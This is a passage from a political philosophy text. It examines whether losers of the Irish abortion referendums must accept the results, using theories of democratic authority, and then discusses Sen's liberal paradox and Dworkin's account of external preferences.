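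Laffoy had told an Oireachtas committee (2017) that the Assembly's conclusions were only recommendations and that the people are sovereign under the constitution. The Assembly did not claim any authority of its own, though some theorists think a body chosen by lottery can have it. If the losing side in 2018 was obliged to accept the new law, the obligation came from the vote of the whole electorate.

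### Wollheim's paradox

Maeve and Nora are hypothetical voters who both believe in democracy, and each was on the losing side of an Irish abortion referendum. Maeve voted against the Eighth Amendment in 1983 because she believed that women have a right to decide whether to continue a pregnancy. Nora voted to keep it in 2018 because she believed that the unborn have a right to life.

In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that people in their position seem to contradict themselves. The argument has four steps, which González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets out in general form. For Nora they are:

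1. The clause ought to stay.
2. Whatever the majority chooses ought to be enacted.
3. The majority chose to remove the clause.
4. So the clause ought to go.

Nora believes the first statement because of her moral views and the second because she is a democrat. The third is a fact. Together, the second and third commit her to the fourth, which appears to contradict the first.

Nora could avoid the problem by weakening the first statement. Perhaps she only ever thought that the clause ought to stay if most people agreed. González-Ricoy compares this to Mary, who is ordering dishes to share with friends and votes for whatever she expects the table to choose. Her policy works as long as some of her friends know what they want to eat. If they all vote as she does, there is no independent preference to follow, so the majority's choice is indeterminate. The suggestion is also untrue of many actual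 voters. Nora may have known from the polls that she would lose, and still voted to keep the clause because she thought it was right.

Alternatively, she could give up the second statement and support majority rule only when it gets the answer right. She might still obey the new law, but only to avoid punishment or because disorder would be worse. Brian Barry observed that if you hold a principle regardless of other people's opinions, you are in effect "setting yourself up as a dictator", though you will probably never have the power. The philosopher Richard Arneson accepts this, and thinks a person who has the correct answer and the power to implement it should do so. González-Ricoy replies that this evades the paradox, which was about a democrat. That's true, but Arneson can fairly ask why Nora should be a democrat when the majority is wrong.

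Most philosophers have preferred to argue that the first and fourth statements are compatible. Wollheim distinguished direct principles, which judge a policy by what it does, from oblique principles, which pick out a policy by how it was chosen. He thought a person could consistently hold a verdict of each kind. In *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967), R. E. Ewin argued that the voter's two statements answer different questions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron later stated the questions more clearly. In his version, Nora's belief that the clause ought to stay is her contribution to a disagreement about abortion, while her belief that it ought to go answers the question "What are we to do, given that we disagree".

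This removes the contradiction, but it would do so for any procedure. González-Ricoy points out that the second statement could refer to the policy chosen by experts, by lottery or by the Pope, and the reasoning would still work. An Irish Catholic could therefore disagree with the Pope about abortion and, without contradicting herself, still hold that his policy ought to be enacted. Nora needs a reason why the policy that ought to be enacted is the one chosen by a majority of voters.

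Nora also has to decide what to do, and her opposition to abortion and her respect for the vote both bear on choices such as whether to blockade a clinic. The philosopher Ross Harrison treats the paradox as an ordinary conflict of principles, like that between telling the truth and saving a life. González-Ricoy rejects this because only one of Nora's principles is about procedure. He seems right about what she believes, but to decide how to act, she still needs to know how much weight the procedure deserves.

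### Does the vote bind because it is probably right?

Joseph Raz's answer starts from the idea that authorities serve people by helping them act on reasons that already apply to them, which he calls the service conception. Under his main test, the normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B would comply better with those reasons by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. He adds that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. A competent pharmacist's authority over the dose a patient takes meets both conditions.

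On this account, the fact that most Irish voters wanted the clause removed matters only if following their decision helps Nora act as she already ought to. Whether someone should accept the result can also vary from person to person, because a person with unusually good judgment has less to gain by deferring.

Raz recognises that authorities who know no more than anyone else can still help by coordinating people. Hospitals, police and courts need a common rule about abortion, and a vote can supply one. But coordination gives people a reason to comply only when they would rather have the common rule than none, as drivers do with the rule about which side of the road to use. Nora doesn't think a rule that permits killing is better than no common rule, and Maeve would have said something similar about a rule that forces women to give birth.

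So Raz's case for the referendum depends largely on whether its result is more reliable than Nora's own judgment. The Condorcet jury theorem, named after the same mathematician as the Condorcet winner, suggests that it could be. Suppose n people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, where n is odd. Each has the same probability p of voting correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is correct is

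P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. The results for voters slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss are as follows.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 0.84 | about 0.999 |
| 0.45 | about 0.16 | under 0.001 |

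If 101 voters each have a 0.55 chance of being right, we should expect about 56 correct votes, five more than half. Chance typically moves the count by about five in either direction, so the majority is sometimes wrong. With 1,001 voters, we should expect about 50 more than half, but chance typically moves the count by only 16. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical random variation grows with its square root. If each voter's chance is 0.45 instead, the expected count falls below half by the same amount, and a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

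If 1,001 citizens voted independently and each had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Nora would have to be right even more often to do better than the majority, so she would have a strong reason to defer to it, and even to change her mind. But this holds only if the votes express judgments and not just preferences.

### What two opposite results do to the theorem

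The Irish results create a difficulty for this argument. With more than a million independent voters, chance has almost no effect on percentages. If each voter had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the correct side's share would almost always fall within 0.2 percentage points of 55 per cent. So on the theorem's assumptions, the actual shares are close to voters' chances of being right or wrong. Voters in 1983 had about a 67 per cent chance of being right if the Eighth Amendment was correct, and about a 33 per cent chance if it wasn't. The same applies to 2018, with the sides reversed. If the two referendums asked the same question and it has one correct answer, voters were much more likely to be wrong than right in one of those years, and the theorem gives no way of telling which.

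A defender can reply that the questions were different, because in 1983 nobody knew how the clause would work, and by 2018 voters had 35 years of experience with it. Senator Catherine Noone, who chaired the parliamentary committee, wrote that doctors did not feel the law supported them in giving women necessary care, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). This could explain why a reasonable person would have voted yes both times. But Maeve and Nora disagree about whether the unborn have a right to life that outweighs a woman's choice, and hospital experience can't settle that.

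The independence condition is also doubtful, because voters share churches, parties, newspapers and families. Suppose 1,001 people belong to seven blocs of 143, each bloc votes as its leader does, and each leader has an independent 0.55 chance of being right. The majority is then right only about 61 per cent of the time, the same as if the seven leaders had voted alone. Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem that allow for some dependence and for voters of differing competence. Steingrüber and Baum accept that weaker conditions can make the theorem usable in real cases, but they think its defenders must show that those conditions hold. For abortion, that would require an independent way of checking people's moral judgments, which would have made the referendum largely unnecessary.

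### If accuracy counts, why not let experts decide?

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the jury theorem applies to experts. If eleven independent experts each have a 0.8 chance of being right, their majority is right about 98.8 per cent of the time, much more often than a majority of 101 ordinary voters at 0.55. An electorate of 1,001 at 0.55 would do slightly better than the experts, so having more voters can make up for their lack of knowledge. But it doesn't help if voters are below 0.5, as they may well be on questions that most people have never studied. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, partly because he thinks most voters are too ignorant or too partisan to use political power responsibly.

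David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. On his view, a justification for political power must be acceptable from every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every reasonable one. People may agree that moral experts exist, but any actual list of them will meet reasonable objections. Objectors may suspect that the selection is biased, even if nobody can identify the bias.

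The Citizens' Assembly faced this problem when it chose its speakers. Laffoy told the committee that she picked speakers for their expertise and impartiality, except for the session on ethics, where the Assembly heard an overview of moral reasoning and then both a pro-life and a pro-choice case. The organisers evidently believed they could find neutral experts on medicine and law, but not on the moral status of the foetus. This supports Estlund's reply in the case of abortion, but the reply is less convincing for technical subjects, where people often agree about who knows more.

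In Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, the quality of decisions matters, but the losers don't have to believe that they were wrong. He argues that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to make better decisions than a random choice would and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Even a mistaken decision has this authority. He compares it to a criminal trial. If a reasonably reliable jury convicts an innocent man, private citizens who know he is innocent still shouldn't break him out of prison or set up their own court.

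Estlund also explains how someone could have a duty without ever agreeing to it. Sometimes refusing consent is wrong, as when a flight attendant asks a passenger to help injured people after a crash. Estlund thinks a passenger who wrongly refuses has the same duty as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent and extends it to a fair and moderately reliable political procedure. Nora would then have a duty to accept the 2018 result even if she never consented to majority rule and even if the majority was wrong.

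Unlike the argument from the jury theorem, this one is compatible with the two opposite results, because a procedure that is only moderately reliable will sometimes reverse itself. Estlund argues, without relying on the theorem, that democratic discussion tends to avoid disasters such as famine, genocide and economic collapse, which count as bad from every qualified point of view. He infers that it probably does better than chance on other questions. The inference seems weak for abortion, because a country could be good at preventing famines and have no particular ability to discover when a human life acquires a right to protection. If the referendum was no better than a coin toss on that question, Estlund's theory gives Nora no more reason to accept its result than to accept the coin's.

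### Respect and an equal say

Waldron thinks people can have reason to accept a vote even if it gets the answer wrong. In what he calls the circumstances of politics, people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Majority decision respects them by giving each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. Under majority rule, unlike in a coin toss, people's views affect the result, and every added vote counts towards its side. Waldron uses a similar argument to oppose judicial review of legislation.

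On Waldron's account, the result binds Nora because her opponents reasoned about the same difficult question and she has no better claim than they do to decide it. He generally treats votes as opinions about justice and the common good, so his argument relies on respect for people's judgment. Preferences determine which side wins, but they don't explain why anyone should obey the result. Torbjörn Tännsjö's definition of a democratic choice, which Arrhenius discusses in *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, doesn't explain this either. Roughly, Tännsjö counts a choice as democratic if the group picks A when most voters prefer A and would have picked B if most had preferred B, where a voter's preference is whatever her ballot shows. The 2018 vote presumably meets this condition, but Nora could agree that it was democratic and still ask why she should obey the result.

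Waldron's argument also faces the bootstrapping problem, since Nora may think abortion should never have gone to a referendum, and she could also object to a vote on whether to hold one. González-Ricoy tries to stop this regress with two reasons that don't depend on disagreement. The first is that overruling the majority for its own good would be paternalistic. The second is that citizens have some right to make their own collective mistakes, because their decisions shape what kind of community they are.

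González-Ricoy says this right can give way when the mistake is too grave morally, or when it affects people who have no say in the decision. Nora believes the 2018 vote was a mistake of both kinds, because she sees the unborn as people it affects who had no say. Maeve could say that the 1983 vote gravely wronged women, as well as girls too young to vote. González-Ricoy's argument is therefore weakest for the people who are hardest to persuade to accept the result.

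Thomas Christiano's theory of public equality explains more fully why an equal say might create a duty. He argues that justice requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally, in a way people can see. But people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour the interests and experiences they know best. If Nora's view prevailed because she was sure of it, she would be treating her judgment as superior to everyone else's, and they would have good reason to fear that it neglected their interests. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all recognise, even when they disagree about everything else, so someone who defies the result puts her own judgment above everyone else's.

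The principle has to apply to whoever loses. In *Referendum result must be respected by legislators* (2018), the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, Ireland's main trade union federation, said it had opposed the amendment in 1983 and called on legislators to respect its removal. If losers should accept a result because everyone's vote counted equally, the 1983 result deserved the same respect until voters changed it. On that principle, the unions could campaign for repeal for 35 years, as Nora can campaign for a new clause, but only without acting as if they had won.

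Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority when it publicly denies people's equal standing, for example by taking away their vote or their basic liberties. These rights against the majority come from the same principle of equality that justifies majority rule. But Maeve and Nora can each claim that her case involves such a denial. Maeve considers control over one's own body a basic liberty, and Nora believes the law now denies equal standing to the unborn, whom she considers people. Christiano can reply that a violation must be one that people can publicly recognise, which a deeply disputed claim may not be. This reply prevents the exception from applying whenever someone claims a violation, but it leaves either woman without protection if she is right and most of her fellow citizens can't see it.

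### Having no superior

Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any strong interest in political decisions matching their preferences, or that one vote among millions gives a person influence worth caring about. In *Rule Over None*, a pair of articles from 2014, he argues that the value of democracy lies in social equality. People have a complaint when they are subject to the decisions of someone who ranks above them, as a servant is to a master, even if the master is kind and usually right. When everyone subject to a decision has an equal opportunity to influence it, no one has a superior of that kind.

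This gives Nora a reason to accept the result even if it was wrong and even if it did nothing for her, because overriding it would mean claiming more power over her fellow citizens than they have over her. Preferences matter even less to this argument than to Waldron's, since the reason comes from the relationship between the voters and would be the same whatever they wanted.

Kolodny's account also explains better than the others why it mattered that the 1983 clause could be put to a new vote. Nobody under 52 in May 2018 had been old enough to vote on it. Parliament could not repeal it, so younger people lived under a decision they'd had no part in. A person who cares about having no superior should want such decisions to remain open to change, and a repeatable referendum serves that aim better than one that settles a matter for good.

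Critics can point out that equal votes may produce unequal relations. Maeve could argue that the 1983 clause lowered women's standing, even though men and women had equal votes on it, because it let the state control women's bodies in a way it never controlled men's. A defender of Kolodny's view can answer that social equality also condemns laws that create a class of inferiors, and that the duty to accept a vote is only one reason among several. But then we need to know which laws create inferiors, and the two sides disagreed about that in both referendums.

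### Could the losers have no duty at all?

Philosophical anarchists think these theories try to justify a duty that most people don't have. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that people have an obligation to decide for themselves what is right, and that they abandon it when they do something merely because an authority told them to. Raz's service conception offers the reply that deferring can be an exercise of judgment. A patient who has good reason to trust her surgeon doesn't give up her autonomy by following his instructions. But this reply applies to the referendum only if Nora has a similar reason to trust the electorate, which is harder to establish because the two referendums had opposite results.

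A. John Simmons defends a more modest anarchism. He thinks a state could have authority over people who had freely consented to it, but that hardly any citizens of actual states have consented. People still have their ordinary moral duties. Nora must not threaten doctors, because threatening people is wrong whatever the constitution says. She may also have practical reasons to support a decent government. But according to Simmons, she has no general duty to obey the law just because it is the law.

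Christiano and Kolodny can answer that the duty to treat fellow citizens as equals doesn't depend on consent, any more than the duty not to threaten them does. Simmons would ask why treating people as equals requires obeying one particular state. The best answer is probably that Nora shares courts, hospitals and laws with the people of Ireland and has to settle with them how these will work. That seems enough to give her some duty to obey, but it doesn't show that the duty outweighs what she believes is at stake.

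It also matters what acceptance would require of Nora, because a law that requires more of people needs a stronger justification. The 2018 law mostly requires people like her to tolerate what others do. Doctors, nurses and midwives can refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions, except in emergencies, as long as they arrange for someone else to care for the patient. The 1983 clause could require far more of a woman on the losing side with an unwanted pregnancy. Nora would object that this comparison leaves out the unborn, who on her view bear the heaviest burden, but it is a fair comparison of what the laws require of the voters themselves.

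### Which right did the votes change?

Both sides in 2018 spoke as if rights exist before anyone votes on them. After the result, the campaign group Save the 8th said in a statement published by Her.ie that the amendment had not created a right to life but "merely acknowledged" one that had always existed. It added, "A wrong does not become right simply because a majority support it." *In Ramah is heard the sound of moaning, of bitter weeping* gives a longer version, in which the group said that the Irish state no longer recognised a right to life for the unborn and that it would oppose the coming legislation. Wollheim found this position puzzling, but the group's supporters could acknowledge that the law had changed and still believe that it should not have.

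Their opponents had argued the same way while the clause was in force. Amnesty International Ireland (2017) called for an end to the daily violation of women's and girls' human rights. If the clause was violating those rights, the 1983 vote had not abolished them. So the two campaigns disagreed about which right existed, but neither thought it came from a majority's preferences.

Some philosophers think they were both mistaken. Jeremy Bentham held that only the law creates rights, and others have argued that a right exists only where a society recognises it. On either view, the 1983 referendum gave the unborn a right and the 2018 referendum took it away. Maeve could still say that the 1983 law was cruel or harmful, but not that it violated a right women already had.

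The votes can't settle whether rights depend on legal or social recognition, because each side can describe what happened in its own terms. Everyone agrees that the two referendums changed which right Irish law recognised. If rights don't depend on recognition, the majority was wrong about a right in at least one of the referendums, and the people it wronged had a claim that its votes could not remove.

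## Sen's case of Lady Chatterley's Lover: can a right survive a unanimous preference?

In both Irish referendums, about a third of voters lost on what many of them considered a fundamental right. Fewer people would lose in this way if a group needed more agreement before it could act. But in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even requiring unanimity doesn't protect everyone, because an outcome that everyone prefers to another can conflict with a very small personal liberty.

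Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, begins with the common objection that majority decision is illiberal. You should be free to paint your walls pink even if most of your neighbours would like them to be white. Sen adds that society should let you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a nosy majority thinks you must sleep on your back. He then examines what happens if a society protects liberty in only "an extremely weak form".

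Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. British prosecutors had taken its publisher to court for obscenity in 1960. There are two people, Prude and Lewd, and three options: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
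| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent and wants nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to.

### From one protected choice each to a cycle

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, so his preference should decide between them, and he prefers to read. "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Prude does, and he prefers not to read. Between Prude reading and Lewd reading, both men prefer that Prude read, so the Pareto condition applies. Writing P, L and N for Prude, Lewd and nobody reading the book, the collective ranking must put:

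- L above N, because of Lewd's liberty;
- N above P, because of Prude's liberty;
- P above L, because both men prefer it.

This is a cycle, and there is an objection to every option. If Lewd gets the book, both men would prefer Prude to have it. If Prude gets it, he reads something he would rather not. If nobody gets it, Lewd can't read a book he wants to.

Sen proved that no aggregation rule can always produce a collective ranking without cycles if it meets two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto, and a third that Sen added, minimal liberalism. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options. A person is decisive over a pair if whichever option she prefers is placed higher in the collective ranking, whatever anyone else wants.

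The proof starts with two people, each decisive over one pair of options. If they have the same pair, any disagreement about it produces a contradiction. If their pairs share one option, rankings like Prude's and Lewd's produce a cycle. If the pairs share no options, there are four options, and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives suitable rankings. One person is decisive over x and y and ranks the options w, x, y, z. The other is decisive over z and w and ranks them y, z, w, x. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the collective ranking must put w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w.

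Unlike Arrow's proof, Sen's doesn't use the independence condition, and it requires the collective ranking only to be free of cycles, which is weaker than transitivity. Describing the options in more detail doesn't seem to remove the conflict between rights and the Pareto condition. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the two can still conflict when people describe the same events in different ways.

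### Why requiring unanimity doesn't help

In the courtyard, a rule that searches need all five votes would protect Ruth's kitchen. Suppose Prude and Lewd adopt a similar rule, under which the book stays where it is unless both vote to move it. If Lewd has it, both vote to give it to Prude. Once Prude has started reading, he would like to put the book away, but Lewd votes against it, so the rule requires him to go on reading. If the book starts in a locked drawer instead, Prude vetoes every proposal to take it out, so Lewd can't read it.

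A veto over every change gives each man power over the other's reading as well as his own. A final say over his own reading would protect each man, and that right is what conflicts with their unanimous preference.

In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), the economist Dennis Mueller considers whether people could avoid the problem by agreeing on their rights beforehand. He finds that rights from a constitution accepted by every member of a community face a similar paradox. People who all agreed to protect some action may later all prefer an outcome that the protection rules out. Mueller thinks such conflicts will be rare, and will do little harm, if the constitution's writers chose the right actions to protect. But the writers still need some way to tell which actions those are.

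### Could Prude give up his right?

A right can be a burden if its holder can never give it up. In 1974, Allan Gibbard proposed that a person's right should lapse when using it would leave them worse off.

Prude's right lets him choose N over P. But if he uses it, Lewd can use his own right to choose L over N, which leaves Prude with the outcome he likes least. Prude does better by not insisting on his right. If it lapses and Lewd's remains, the collective ranking is P, then L, then N, with no cycle. This is Lewd's own ranking, but Prude also prefers P to L, the outcome he would get by insisting. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of liberty as consistent with the Pareto condition and unrestricted domain.

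Sen had two objections to this solution. First, Prude might not want to make the deal. He may wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book but still believe that Lewd's reading is none of his business, and so refuse to bargain over it. Second, someone would have to enforce the deal, because Prude could take the book, promise to read it and leave it closed, which would give him his first choice and Lewd his last. Enforcement would mean watching Prude read, and Sen thought this kind of policing would itself seriously threaten liberty.

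Gibbard's defenders can answer that people keep private promises all the time without anyone enforcing them. If Prude freely promises to read the book and does so, nobody has violated his right. But then his promise justifies the outcome, whereas the Pareto condition would have required the same outcome even if he had refused to promise anything.

### Rights as limits on what there is to rank

Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat a right as the power to fix the order of two options in a collective ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argued that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and the group then chooses among the possibilities that remain, "if there are any choices left to make!" Suppose someone has a right to choose between living in New York and Massachusetts. Once she chooses Massachusetts, the group can no longer consider options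 in which she lives in New York.

In Sen's example, Prude decides not to read, which rules out P, and Lewd decides to read, which rules out N. Only L remains, so there is nothing to rank and no cycle. Both men still prefer P to L. Nozick can accept this because nobody has violated anyone's rights, and the two are free to strike a bargain. So on his account, the Pareto condition does not apply where people's rights have settled the outcome.

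For Nozick, it would also matter who owns the book. If it belongs to Prude, he may lock it away, and Lewd's right to decide what he reads doesn't entitle him to Prude's copy. Sen doesn't say who owns the book, so Nozick's theory can't settle the case.

Nozick also assumes that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time. Dowding and van Hees (2003) argue in *The Construction of Rights* that people would have almost no rights if rights had to be co-possible. For example, two groups may each have a right to march down the high street, but they can't both do it at noon on Saturday. Dowding and van Hees instead derive rights from more basic moral values, and do not expect rights alone to make up a theory of justice. Ungureanu argues that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights, which treats rights as side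 constraints. Ungureanu thinks Sen's framework cannot represent such constraints.

### Rights as permitted actions

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) offered a game-theoretic alternative to Sen's account. A game form lists what each person can do and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not what anyone wants. On this approach, a right consists of the actions its holder may take and limits on what others may do in response.

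Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell the main example. Two men, here called Adam and Ben, each own a white shirt and a blue one. Adam wants their shirts to match and Ben wants them to differ. They dress at the same time, without knowing what the other wants, and each tries to avoid his own worst outcome. Adam's is wearing blue while Ben wears white, and Ben's is both of them wearing blue, so they both put on white.

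Adam and Ben both wear white, though Ben would rather wear blue when Adam wears white. If Ben is decisive over his own shirt in Sen's sense, society must not choose the outcome where both wear white, so his right has been violated. But Ben chose his own shirt, and it is hard to see who could have violated his right. If each man had instead chosen in the hope of getting his best outcome, Adam would have worn white and Ben blue. The same preferences can therefore lead to different results when people choose freely, and a rule that determines results from preferences alone cannot allow for this.

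Pattanaik and Xu also think that Sen's example is a poor model of people running their own lives. There is only one copy of the book, so a planner has to allocate it. We can avoid this by giving each man his own copy. Suppose Prude would rather not read his copy whatever Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read his whatever Prude does. Then Lewd reads, Prude doesn't, and both have exercised their rights. But they may both still prefer that Prude read and Lewd not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up with an outcome they like less than another they could have reached. The game-form account describes many rights better, but rights defined this way can still conflict with the Pareto condition.

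Preferences may also affect whether someone has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a conservative society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A wife stays at home, and her husband would punish her if she went out alone. If she stays because she fears punishment, they think he has violated her right, even without punishing her. If she would have stayed at home anyway, they think he hasn't violated it, though he might have if she had wanted to go out. The second verdict seems doubtful. On Niko Kolodny's view of social equality, a woman whose husband stands ready to punish her has a complaint even on days when she would rather be at home.

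Sen replied that we can't decide which actions to permit without considering their results. For example, whether people may smoke next to others depends on how the smoke affects those others. He also complained that accounts like Nozick's rule out trading one violation of rights against another. In one of his examples, a woman can save a friend from a violent attack only by breaking into someone's office to find out where it will happen. The economist Robert Sugden's *Rights* (1993) reviews this complaint and argues that there are good reasons to rule out such trades if rights come from a contract. Someone who accepts limits on his conduct in return for other people's restraint may not have agreed that they can ignore those limits whenever that would do more good. But it would be odd to sign a contract that forbade a break-in even when it would save your life.

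### Giving up the Pareto condition

Sen's solution was to weaken the Pareto condition. He thought a unanimous preference shouldn't always prevail, because people's reasons for it matter. Prude and Lewd both prefer P to L only because each cares about what the other reads. Prude wants to keep Lewd from enjoying the book, and Lewd wants Prude to have to read it. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, says that thinking about the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity", and that it bears on how people form preferences when their lives are interdependent.

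In 1976 Sen proposed counting only the preferences that people want the group to count. Lewd might say, "I'd love to see Prude read it, but that's up to him." The group would count only Lewd's preference for reading the book himself over not reading it. The preferences that count would no longer unanimously favor P over L, so the group would rank L first, then N, then P. Prude could break the cycle in the same way, and only one of them needs to. If neither is willing, the cycle remains. In 1970 he had suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on voting rules than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

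Other economists keep the Pareto condition and weaken the rights instead. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* places Gibbard in this group along with Julian Blau, and proposes further ways to weaken rights. Blau observed in 1975 that Prude and Lewd both meddle, because each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. He proposed that rights should lapse in such cases. But then Lewd would lose his freedom to read because of how he and Prude feel about each other's reading, and people are most likely to need a right when others want to meddle.

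The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell use a similar conflict to argue against giving fairness or rights any weight of their own, on the grounds that anyone who does so must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off. Whether this applies to Prude depends on what "worse off" means. Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it. But if Lewd reads it, Prude avoids reading a book he finds disgusting, and somebody else's reading may have no effect on his life. He is worse off only if it benefits him to have his wishes about Lewd's reading satisfied.

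### Preferences about other people's lives

At the 1960 obscenity trial, the prosecutor asked the jurors whether they would want their wives or servants to read Lawrence's novel. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this kind of wish an external preference because it is about what other people should have or do, whereas a personal preference is about what someone wants for himself. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that external preferences corrupt a procedure that is supposed to count everyone equally.

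One of Dworkin's examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents of a town would use the pool, 45 would use the theatre and 15 would use neither. If the town counts only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins 45 to 40. But if the other 15 support the pool because they admire athletes, and the town counts their support, the pool wins 55 to 45. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's approval of them as well as from their own preferences.

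External preferences can also work against people. Dworkin imagines racists who are not sick themselves but want scarce medicine to go to a white man instead of a black man who needs it more. If their preferences count, the black man's chance of treatment depends on what they think of him.

External preferences are hard to subtract from the total because people's votes don't reveal them. A neighbour who votes for Ruth's feeding ban might do so because the cats keep him awake or because he disapproves of people like Ruth. Personal preferences can also depend on external ones. A white student may want white classmates for himself, but only because he is prejudiced. Dworkin therefore thinks that some decisions should not depend on the count at all, and he explains rights this way. A right trumps the ordinary argument that a policy would satisfy more preferences, and people need rights where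 external preferences are likely to affect the result.

The conflict in Sen's example disappears if external preferences are excluded. Prude's only personal preference is not to read the book, and Lewd's is to read it. The rest of each ranking is at least partly about what the other man does. Giving the book to Lewd satisfies both personal preferences. Under Sen's revised Pareto condition, Lewd also gets the book if either man withdraws his meddling preferences.

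Dworkin's filter, applied to the 1956 school bill, would exclude much or all of the Southern Democrats' hostility to integrated schools. But many white northerners with no children in southern schools wanted those schools integrated because they thought segregation was unjust, and that preference is external too.

### Hart's criticism and Dworkin's reply

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979). He imagined a vote on whether to allow homosexual relationships, in which the homosexual minority wins because heterosexual liberals support its freedom. The liberals' preferences are external, but the losing side can't complain of double counting, because each liberal counted once, like everyone else. Giving the liberals' preferences no weight seems inconsistent with counting people equally.

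Hart also denied that a majority which restricts a minority's freedom must regard the minority as inferior. The majority may think its own ideals are better and still give the minority's votes equal weight, in which case the minority loses because it is smaller. And he thought Dworkin was mistaken about what makes restricting freedom wrong. If people have a right to worship freely only because prejudice would otherwise affect the vote, they would not need the right in a society without prejudice. A majority could then close a church just to get the land. Hart's main objection to denying someone freedom of worship was what it does to her life, and it would be no less bad for her if the government denied this freedom to everyone.

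Dworkin's reply in the early 1980s relied less on the idea of double counting. Suppose many people think that Sarah's preferences should count twice as much as anyone else's, just because she is Sarah. If the procedure gives effect to their view, Sarah will get more than others with equally strong preferences. Nazis who want Jews' preferences to count for less, or for nothing, have the same kind of view with the opposite aim. Dworkin argued that a procedure cannot consistently count everyone equally while giving weight to the view that some people should count for less.

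He also replied to the objection about a society without prejudice. A right, he argued, depends on a general risk that external preferences will affect a certain kind of decision, so people keep it even when prejudice happens to be absent. He added that rights are trumps over a particular background justification, in this case the satisfaction of preferences, and that a society with a different justification might need different rights.

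This reply is convincing about the Nazis, whose preference is about whose preferences should count, but less so about Prude. He may accept that Lewd counts as much as he does and still believe that nobody should read an indecent book. Dworkin thinks that a law based on contempt for Lewd's way of life would still deny him equal respect, but Prude can reply that he condemns only the book. Nora, the hypothetical Irish voter who believes that the unborn have a right to life, could also say that her view implies no contempt for women. If the filter excludes her view because it is about what other people may do, she will say that this assumes the unborn have no claim of their own. To decide whether a preference is an illegitimate interference or a concern for someone's rights, we may have to answer the question people are voting on.

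The reply also doesn't answer Hart's point about the importance of liberty. People value the freedom to worship, speak or choose whom to love because of what it lets them do, whether or not anyone disapproves. Equality may explain why everyone should have a freedom that some people have, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have it in the first place.

### Malice and laundering

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but in 1977 he proposed excluding antisocial preferences, those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else. Harsanyi also wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.

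Whether Harsanyi's rule excludes Lewd's preference depends on why he wants Prude to read the book. If he would enjoy Prude's embarrassment, the preference is at least a little malicious. But in Pattanaik and Xu's version, he thinks the book is excellent and would like Prude to read it. Both motives produce the same ranking, and the rule excludes only the malicious one. If the friendly motive counts, Sen's cycle returns, because kindness can also conflict with another person's liberty.

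In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compares two ways of protecting people from other people's preferences. Rights filter a procedure's outputs by ruling out certain results, however many people want them, while laundering filters its inputs by ignoring certain preferences before the count. Goodin argues that laundering need not be disrespectful, because people already do it to themselves. Someone can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. And when people have to defend a policy in public, they leave out wishes they would be ashamed to give as reasons.

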